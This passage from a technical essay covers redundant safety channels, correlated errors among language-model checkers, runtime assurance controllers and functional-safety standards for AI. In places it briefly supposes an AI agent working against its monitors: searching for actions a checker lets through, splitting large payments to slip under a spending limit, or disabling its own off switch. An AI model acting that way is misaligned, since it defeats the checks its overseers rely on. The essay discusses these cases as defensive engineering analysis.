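The second line follows because only an imperfect channel can fail. It is conservative because it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does. The third line is the definition of conditional probability. The last step is the important one. It holds because whether B has a fault is the same on every demand, so knowing that B has one doesn't change the probability that this demand defeats A. Learning that B failed on this demand, however, would suggest that the demand is hard, which is why a covariance term appears when both channels are known to be fallible.

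Some causes, such as a fault in a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of the danger, could still defeat both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these, so the bound becomes approximately C + pA × pB. They suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA and 1 in 100 for pB. With these values, pA × pB is also 1 in 100,000, so the system fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000. That is 50 times lower than the failure rate of A alone, and it requires an assessor to be only 99% sure that B is perfect.

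Improving the channels further has little effect. If pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors not claim a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

The proof also assumes that pA and pB are known, but an assessor has only estimates, and one discovery can undermine both. If A fails in testing because its developers misread the requirements, the developers of B may have misread them too. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, give an example in which an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 100. Multiplying these bounds gives 1 in 10 million, but if the assessor knows nothing else, the guaranteed bound on the system's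 probability of failure is only about 1 in 20.

This is because the two 5% doubts may be the same doubt. In the worst case, both estimates are always wrong together, and when they are, A could fail on every demand and B could be faulty. The assessor can still be at least 90% confident that the product holds, but the remaining doubt dominates the average. Ruling out the extremes greatly improves the bound. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no higher than 1 in 1,000 and pB no higher than 1 in 10, the bound is at most 1 in 100,000.

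### Protections that act when they should not

Since either of Sizewell B's systems can shut down the reactor alone, the second one brings its own unnecessary shutdowns. A low demand rate does not reduce these. A protection that has to act once in ten years has the whole ten years in which to act by mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count both kinds of failure, each multiplied by its cost:

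risk = (cost of an accident × rate of missed demands) + (cost of a false action × rate of false actions)

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that watches a working system and raises an alarm when it detects a violation. If a false alarm does little harm, a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect reduces the overall risk considerably. If a false alarm is dangerous, designers need much stronger evidence about the monitor, or a different design.

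A false alarm can be dangerous, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. The designers of a monitor on the aircraft had assumed that any roll rate above 40 degrees per second must be faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays as they tried to recover. The monitor did exactly what its specification required, so proving that it met the specification would not have helped.

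Attempts to suppress false alarms can also undo a monitor's independence. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 over Europe stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device measured the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of the main computers was faulty but still counted as working, so the crew did not get the warning. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had better data.

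A monitor on an AI agent can easily raise more false alarms than real ones. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one is dangerous, a monitor that wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 harmless actions will block about ten harmless actions for every dangerous one.

### When one language model checks another

Arguments for layering AI safeguards also often rely on multiplying failure probabilities. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the chance of a safety failure falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion when several techniques would all have to fail at once and their failures are independent.

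Language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder to choose a checker, because the most accurate models are the obvious candidates. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this method overrated models less accurate than the grader because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

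Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

In a test of simple classifiers that read the internal activations of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both members of a pair accepted a false claim hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than whether the models in a pair came from the same family.

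The formula also shows that correlation does the most damage when errors are rare. If two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, together they miss 0.0001 + 0.26 × 0.0099, or about 0.27%. The second checker therefore reduces misses less than fourfold, compared with a hundredfold if the errors were independent. At small error rates the correlation is close to beta, so 0.26 corresponds to a beta of roughly 26%. The correlation may differ on a new task, so this value is only a guide to the scale.

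Larger panels have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to about 2.6. The items included many on which people disagree, so the panel might do better on clearer questions.

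Some other evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, but any forecasters will miss in the same direction when an event surprises everyone. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on one task and 21% on another. Even these overlaps may be higher than independent errors would produce. If two models each err independently on 10% of cases, they share only about 5% of the cases that either gets wrong.

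*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the most direct test for AI agents, which ran several checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but both missed 29. When one of those models was paired with a set of 174 fixed text patterns, only 7 actions got past both, close to the 8 expected if their errors were independent, even though the patterns alone missed more actions than either model.

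Yang does not claim to have established independence, because the sample was too small. The patterns also depended heavily on familiar material, and missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set from areas they had not been written for. A check that misses half of the dangerous actions removes only about half of the remaining risk, however independent it is. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the patterns' misses by a fifth across all 560 actions but caught nothing that had got past a panel of three models, so a checker's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks.

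It is not clear how much of the correlation between models' errors comes from hard inputs and how much from shared training. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes most of the joint failure of layered defences to the difficulty of the input. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, which explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, though an item may be easy for people and hard for every model. Under either explanation, a second language model is likely to struggle where the first one does. The same may be true of a different type of model, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built for making judgements erred largely in the same places as language models.

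Littlewood and Rushby's theorem does not help with a pair of language models, because neither has a realistic chance of being perfect. It is not useful for Yang's text patterns either, because they certainly have faults, so pB is 1 and the bound is no better than the failure probability of the model beside them. Their value comes from the measured lack of correlation. A better candidate for channel B would be a short program that refuses any payment above a fixed amount. Engineers could prove that its code is correct, and most of the remaining doubt would go into C. For example, the agent might split a large payment into many small ones, which the limit was not designed to catch.

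The theorem also assumes randomly selected demands, as does any failure rate estimated from ordinary tests. An attacker, or an agent working against its safeguards, can search for an action that A will let through. For that action, A's failure probability is close to 1, however well A did in testing, so the bound rises from pA × pB to about pB. The assessor's confidence in B still holds, because no input can make a perfect channel fail.

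## Safety controllers that override a learned controller

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a simple one, as Sizewell B does, but in machines that are usually moving when the danger arises. A simple, trusted monitor watches the complex controller and hands control to a trusted backup before the machine crosses a safety limit. If the design is right, engineers can prove that the machine stays within the limit whatever the complex controller does, even if that controller is a neural network nobody understands. The proof depends instead on assumptions about the machine, its sensors and its backup, and the main difficulty in practice is ensuring that these assumptions hold.

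### Using a program that nobody can verify

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is a slow method, but simple enough to prove correct. Suppose a faster program exists that nobody can verify. Its users can still get correct results every time:

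1. The fast program may rearrange the list only through a small verified routine, which cannot add, delete or change an item.
2. A timer limits how long the fast program may take.
3. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
4. If the fast program runs out of time or fails the check, bubble sort does the job.

The result would be correct even if a person did the fast program's part by hand.

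Commands to a physical machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether "turn three degrees left" is the correct command. Sha's method checks only whether the backup controller could still recover after the machine carried out the command. If it could, the command goes through, even if it looks odd.

Sha gives the practical example of the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and was new when the 777 was introduced. The secondary one uses the older Boeing 747's control laws, which engineers had understood for decades. Under the normal controller, the 777 is supposed to stay in conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

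### Why the monitor has to switch early

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state where the limit currently holds, from the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the limit intact from then on. A monitor that guards the edge of the constraint set acts too late. The paper gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything, although no controller can prevent the crash.

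Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and they start working 0.2 seconds after the monitor triggers them.

1. During the reaction time, the vehicle covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres.
2. Braking to a standstill takes 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.
3. The monitor therefore has to begin the stop at least 12 metres from the obstacle.

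If it waits until the distance is 11 metres, only 9 metres remain for braking, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.2 metres per second. In general, with distance d, speed v, reaction time τ and braking rate b, the vehicle is safe if

d ≥ v × τ + v² / (2b)

The rule for any machine has the same form. Let x be the machine's present state, u the command that the complex controller wants, and F(x, u) the state that the command would lead to one time step later. Then the monitor

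- passes on u if F(x, u) is in the safe set, and
- otherwise applies the backup's command.

A short proof shows that the machine never leaves the safe set. The machine starts in the set. If the monitor accepts a command, the next state is in the set because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor refuses, the backup by definition keeps the machine in the set. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The proof holds whether u comes from a neural network, a person or a random number generator, so engineers don't have to repeat it when somebody retrains the network. The same filter can also protect the hardware while a controller is still learning by trial and error.

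The monitor does have to allow for what the controller might do before the backup takes over. The 12-metre stopping distance is correct only if the vehicle holds its speed during the reaction time. If the learned controller is accelerating at 3 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, the vehicle reaches 10.6 metres per second and needs 13.3 metres to stop. A guarantee that covers every possible controller must therefore be based on the hardest acceleration the motor can produce. A common way to do this, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the safe set by a margin based on the length of a time step and the fastest rate at which the state can change.

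### What the margin costs

Sensors and brakes are never exactly as good as the model assumes. The table shows how less favourable assumptions change the braking example. The last column gives the vehicle's highest permitted speed when only the next 12 metres are known to be clear.

| Assumption | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Highest speed with 12 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 m | 10 m/s |
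| The sensor may overstate the distance by 1 m | 13 m | 9.5 m/s |
| The reaction takes 0.5 s | 15 m | 8.7 m/s |
| The road is wet and braking is half as strong | 22 m | 7.3 m/s |
| All three | 26 m | 6.3 m/s |

Allowing for all three reduces the vehicle's speed by more than a third, even on dry days when the sensor is accurate, but without these allowances the safety proof doesn't apply to the real vehicle. In formal methods for uncertain systems, the engineer makes this choice explicitly by setting a bound on the disturbance, such as a maximum wind speed, and the proof covers everything within that bound. The methods don't determine what the bound should be. Adding a margin to the distance doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether, so some recent work, such as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), extends the approach to perception.

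Even with the guarantee, the quality of the learned controller matters. Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a way to raise confidence, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A controller that keeps triggering the backup gets little work done, and each intervention is another occasion on which the protection has to work.

Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. If that happens as soon as the machine is inside the safe set, a bad controller may steer it straight back toward the edge, and the machine will jerk as control switches back and forth between the main controller and the backup. A "latched" design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person deciding to switch back.

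### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex either accepts a command or throws it away. Another type of filter changes the command as little as it can, using a control barrier function. This is a function h that measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter chooses the command u closest to the one the controller wants, subject to

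rate of change of h under u ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The condition therefore allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. h is a control barrier function only if there is always at least one command that satisfies the condition and that the machine can carry out.

For the vehicle, leaving out the reaction time, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, or d − v²/(2b). If α(h) is simply h per second, the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

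a ≤ b × (h/v − 1)

| Distance to the obstacle at 10 m/s | Margin h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | Acceleration of up to 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | Constant speed, but no acceleration |
| 15 m | 5 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

A Simplex monitor would leave the same vehicle alone until it was 10 metres away and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier filter is gentler on passengers and machinery, but it intervenes much earlier. A steeper α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt.

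The filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and the problem may have no solution if h or the model is wrong. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) identifies this risk in an earlier method for planning safe paths, where the allowance for tracking error could make the problem unsolvable while the machine was running. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such moments, so in practice the barrier filter still needs one.

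### When the safe set or the backup is in doubt

A one-line formula describes the safe set for a vehicle on a straight road, but engineers may be unable to compute the set for a machine with dozens of interacting variables. The approximations they can compute may be so small that the machine can hardly move.

Engineers usually get around this by simulating the backup while the machine is running. Before accepting a command, the monitor predicts where it would lead and what the backup would do from there. It accepts the command only if the predicted path stays within the limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Engineers then need to identify only a small set of safe end states, but predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

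Simulation also helps when the backup itself may be unsafe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, dropped the requirement that anyone verify the backup in advance. In designs of this kind, the backup only proposes a plan for reaching safety, and a checker examines each plan:

1. The machine starts with one plan that has passed the check.
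2. The main controller proposes a command, and the backup proposes a plan that starts from where the command would lead.
3. If the plan passes, the machine carries out the command and stores the plan.
4. If the plan fails, the machine follows the last one it stored.

A bad proposal from the backup therefore reduces performance but not safety. In one case study, neural networks kept simulated groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands. People now have to trust the checker and its model of how the aircraft moves.

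Some systems have no usable model. In Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, the system being controlled is a conversation with a language model. A second model, the observer, checks each proposed reply against a set of constraints and can block it, request another or redirect the conversation. The researchers tried this in small talk, autism therapy at home and the calming of conflicts in schools. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because the observer can't be certain what state the conversation is in, and social norms are hard to turn into testable conditions. A conversation also has no equivalent of a braking distance to show when the observer must step in. The observer is better described as a well-structured learned guardrail than as runtime assurance in Sha's sense.

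The proof also assumes that the monitor and backup run correctly and on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the monitor, backup and complex controller share a computer, an operating system crash can stop all three. One remedy is to put the monitor and backup on a separate chip. *S3A* (2012) does this to protect a plant even when malware has taken over the main controller. This separation raises the design from degree 3 to degree 4 in the earlier ranking.

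### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The aircraft then automatically rolled its wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

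The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is runtime assurance with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path, with a buffer, would touch the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. On the F-16, it always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. Engineers could verify a single fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognised it from their training.

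The requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Not interfering ranked above preventing collisions because pilots could switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and began their recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a later intervention is not a nuisance.

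Auto GCAS does not fail closed: it stays inactive if a system it relies on has failed. Otherwise, wrong data about which way is up might lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also uses GPS and a terrain database, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). An obstacle missing from the database would therefore not trigger it.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the developers, reports that the system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014 and is installed on more than 600 F-16s. Such counts depend on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. Crashes of the type the system is designed to prevent caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of them. If that is right,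 the system fails about once in 50 demands, which would be within the range for SIL 1. That is modest by chemical-plant standards, but a large improvement for pilots who had no protection before.

Human pilots wanted the off switch, and having it made them trust the system. But an AI pilot with the same switch could disable its own limit, so the switch would have to be out of its reach.

### Learned pilots and the standard for unmanned aircraft

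The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test flight software, including learned controllers. In 2023, an AI agent flew it in a practice dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports a flight at more than 550 miles per hour with the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, on board.

The tests have since moved towards more realistic tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used infrared sensor data to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. In July, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2026), announced that an AI agent was also flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, under human supervision.

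According to Bennet's *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (2026), the X-62A follows the AI's commands only within limits that its users set. Pilots also stay aboard and are responsible for safety, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). A human backup needs a wide margin because an aircraft at 550 miles per hour travels about 250 metres during each second of reaction time. The flights show that learned controllers can do the job, but there have been too few flights to show that these controllers are safe without a backup. An agent that failed on one intercept in ten would still have about a 6% chance of completing 27 without a failure.

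An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to take over. ASTM International, a standards organisation, addressed this in F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance. Under this approach, most of what developers must prove concerns the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers. They may then be able to certify an aircraft whose main controller could never meet the existing rules. A second edition extended the standard to other kinds of filter.

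F3269 also allows several backups, for example one each for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These can conflict, since an aircraft about to hit a hill may have to turn into a no-fly zone to avoid it. One experimental design handles the most urgent danger first, even if this breaks the other limit. A combined backup could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it costs far more and takes longer to develop.

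### Machine protection at scientific facilities

Staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility near Chicago, have begun to let language-model agents operate some of its instruments. In one session, a user asked for a detailed scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in an overview image, fitted a line to it, calculated the centre and started the scan there.

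Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend treating an AI agent as a "fallible operator". The agent's prompt may describe the safety limits but must not be relied on to enforce them. Limits on motor range and speed, on which shutters may be open together and on exposure time belong in the firmware or the control system where possible, and otherwise in fixed program code. A request outside the limits should fail closed before it reaches the hardware. The facility's existing machine-protection systems still override the agent, and a human operator can do so at any time. These recommendations are drawn from several deployments, but they don't include measurements of how many accidents the arrangement prevents.

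The facility's problem is easier than the F-16's in one important way. An aircraft in a dive keeps falling while its monitor rejects commands, but a stationary motor stays where it is when the control system rejects a command to move it, and that is usually safe. The protection therefore needs no backup controller or prediction, and it doesn't matter how slowly the agent responds.

### Machines without a safe stop

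A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller can put it into a circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft's backup can choose an orbit that stays away from other objects. Hobbs and colleagues treat both as safe endings because the machine can repeat the same path without breaking a limit. Circling gives a person or a trusted landing system time to take over before the aircraft runs short of fuel.

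Two-legged robots have a similar problem. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Either is fine for most factory machines, but a walking robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over and may land on the person who pressed the button.

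A category 1 stop could let the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off. The leg motors, the battery and the program that keeps the robot balanced would have to keep working until it is down, which makes them part of the safety function. If that program is a neural network, the network has to meet the safety standard. The alternative is a simpler, verified program that only lowers the robot to the ground. It would work from a limited set of postures, and the monitor would have to keep the robot within them, which would probably make the robot slower and reduce how much it can carry.

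Researchers have applied barrier filters to walking robots, so the mathematics extends to balance. But those filters act through the motors and cannot work when the power fails. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has started a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that stay upright only through active control. Until such a robot has a proven way to get down safely, keeping people beyond the distance it can fall is the more dependable protection.

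## Safety functions that themselves need machine learning

A pressure switch needs no machine learning because a simple instrument can measure pressure, but no instrument measures whether something is a pedestrian. Software that recognizes pedestrians usually relies on a neural network trained on examples, so an independent check that keeps a self-driving car from hitting people may need its own neural network. That network may miss the same pedestrians as the one it checks.

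Designers can give the safety check a cruder task that requires no recognition, or accept a learned check and try to make its mistakes differ from the main system's. Standards bodies are only beginning to write rules for the second option.

### Guarding an AI system and assuring it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two approaches to the safety of systems that contain AI. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that they can verify by conventional means. In the trustworthiness perspective, they try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing, fine-tuning and internal guardrails.

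One argument for guards is that critical systems may need failure rates as low as one in a billion, which is far too low to demonstrate by testing. Engineers of conventional systems make up the difference by understanding in detail how the system works, but nobody understands a large neural network that well. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that none of the corporate or national AI safety frameworks examined mentioned guards or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

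Guards alone aren't enough either, because they can depend on machine learning for perception. A self-driving car builds a local model of its surroundings, which records where the road, the other vehicles and the people are. It then chooses an action using a second model of how these things move. Engineers can write and verify a conventional program, independent of the route-planning software, that rejects any action that would bring the car too close to something in the local model. But if a neural network builds the local model and misses a pedestrian, the program will approve a path straight through the pedestrian.

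Several published safety layers for self-driving cars, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, have this weakness because they check the car's actions against the same local model that the main system uses.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum. A guard close to the AI may use machine learning for perception, in which case it needs some assurance of its own. A conventional guard further from the AI should catch what the learned one misses.

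Sometimes designers can avoid the problem by changing the task. A drone that is safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace needs only conventional navigation and guidance systems to detect that it is leaving and turn it back. An autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own fenced track doesn't have to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, a reactor's protection system doesn't need a detailed picture of the inside of the core, because a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity can show that the core is safe.

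### Braking without knowing what is ahead

A car on a public road cannot be fenced off, but it can measure the distance to an object without recognising what the object is. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser light, and both calculate distance from the time the reflection takes to return. A guard can compare that distance with the car's stopping distance and brake if the margin is too small, whether the object is a child or a parked van.

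The guard also can't tell a child from a cardboard box. The main system may correctly decide that it can drive over the box, while the guard detects an obstruction and brakes as hard as it can. Designers can make the main system steer around anything likely to trigger the guard, but it will then often have to take a worse route.

A more serious limit is that a system can't tell from distance alone what a person is about to do. The vehicle in the previous section's braking example travels at 10 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 5 metres per second every second. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 5 metres ahead, the vehicle covers 2 metres before the brakes take effect, brakes over the remaining 3 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 8.4 metres per second. A system that had recognised somebody waiting at the kerb could have slowed the vehicle to 6 metres per second beforehand,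 and the vehicle would then have stopped in time.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association, which found that the automatic emergency brakes on sale were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. Some of these systems use learned perception. Forward collisions are also only some of the hazards. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, which emergency brakes do not address.

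A reasonable reply is that a guard acting at the last second doesn't need to determine how the danger arose. It has only a few responses, mainly braking and swerving, so a small set of simple guards might cover most cases. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different guards for different conditions. For example, a guard for heavy traffic could combine radar with emergency braking, while one for motorways could control the car's speed using a camera that looks further ahead and doesn't rely on machine learning. A separate detector would select the right guard. Engineers would have to assure the detector too, but telling a motorway from a traffic jam is much easier than recognising everything on the road.

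Designers can keep hard braking rare by putting a learned guard between the main system and the emergency brake. Some nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system brings the reactor back into its normal range before the shutdown system has to act. In a car, the learned guard could treat every object as an unidentified obstruction and change lanes early. If the emergency brake is designed to be dependable enough without the guard, a poor guard makes the ride less comfortable but doesn't invalidate the safety calculation. That calculation must include the guard's failures if designers rely on it to reduce how often the emergency brake is needed.

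### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

When ISO/IEC (2024) published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. It classifies AI first by what it does in relation to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
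|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network recognises a pedestrian and applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network looks for signs that a sensor is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that decides automatically | A language model writes part of a shutdown program |
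| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | A language model writes part of a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often a shutdown system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model runs in an isolated compartment, and the safety system ignores its output |

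A system needs more than separate hardware to be at level D. The learned tank controller discussed earlier would be at level C even with a completely separate shutdown system, because it let the pressure rise ten times as often and so increased the number of demands on that system.

Level B is also easy to overlook because the finished equipment may contain no AI. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard expects that off-the-shelf products will increasingly contain code written by language models. A plant that buys shutdown controllers from two suppliers may then get programs written by the same model, with some of the same mistakes.

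### A hydrogen forecast beside a shutdown system

The designers of a system that forecasts hydrogen leaks on ships chose level D. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) consider a ship taking on compressed hydrogen as fuel. If hydrogen leaks into the enclosed space around the tank connections and reaches 4% of the air, the lowest concentration at which it can burn, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. The shutdown is effective but expensive and disruptive, so operators would prefer to deal with a leak earlier.

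The AI works in two stages:

1. A group of neural networks estimates the rate of the leak from the first sensor readings.
2. A statistical model forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is.

The operators see the forecast and decide what to do. A conventional safety controller still triggers the shutdown, independently of the forecast. In tests on data from hydrogen releases in a rectangular channel, not on a ship, the average error in predicted concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01.

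The main benefit of the separation is that an error in the forecast can't hold the valves open. But the forecast is meant to let operators act before the shutdown system has to, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. This weakens the case for level D, which is defensible only if the plant owner designs the shutdown system for the number of leaks it would face without the forecast and can show that a wrong forecast would not add to that number.

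In this design, the forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensors. A sensor stuck at a low reading would make the forecast too optimistic and could delay the shutdown. The shutdown would have this weakness even without the AI, and adding the AI doesn't protect against it.

### Technology classes and the new IEC 61508

TR 5469 also classifies AI technology by how well engineers can assure its safety. They can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. For class II, they need methods beyond those standards but can identify ones that would be sufficient. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods in 2024.

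| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards and additional methods | No known way to reduce the risk enough |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

An AI system that nobody can assure is therefore acceptable only if it is kept apart from the safety function. The same is true of a system that continues to learn while in use, because the table's upper row applies only to systems that have finished learning.

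Different parts of one system may belong to different classes. The software library that performs a neural network's multiplications can be class I, since it is ordinary code, while the trained network that uses it is more likely to be class II or III. A pedestrian detector at level A1 would require a demanding programme of work if it were class II and would have no accepted route if it were class III. The definitions do not settle which class applies, because they depend on whether adequate methods exist, and experts can disagree about that.

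The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these categories as "software technology classes", defined in Part 4. The 2025 draft of Part 1 applied the standard to class I, and to class II together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The SIL concept could still apply to hardware that runs class III software. The software part of the draft was less clear about class III, which it listed alongside the other classes. IEC marked the draft as subject to change and unsuitable for reference, so designers cannot rely on either part as a rule.

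The summary of Part 1's final text mentions a clarified scope for AI but does not state which classes the standard covers. IEC still listed the edition as in development after the November vote.

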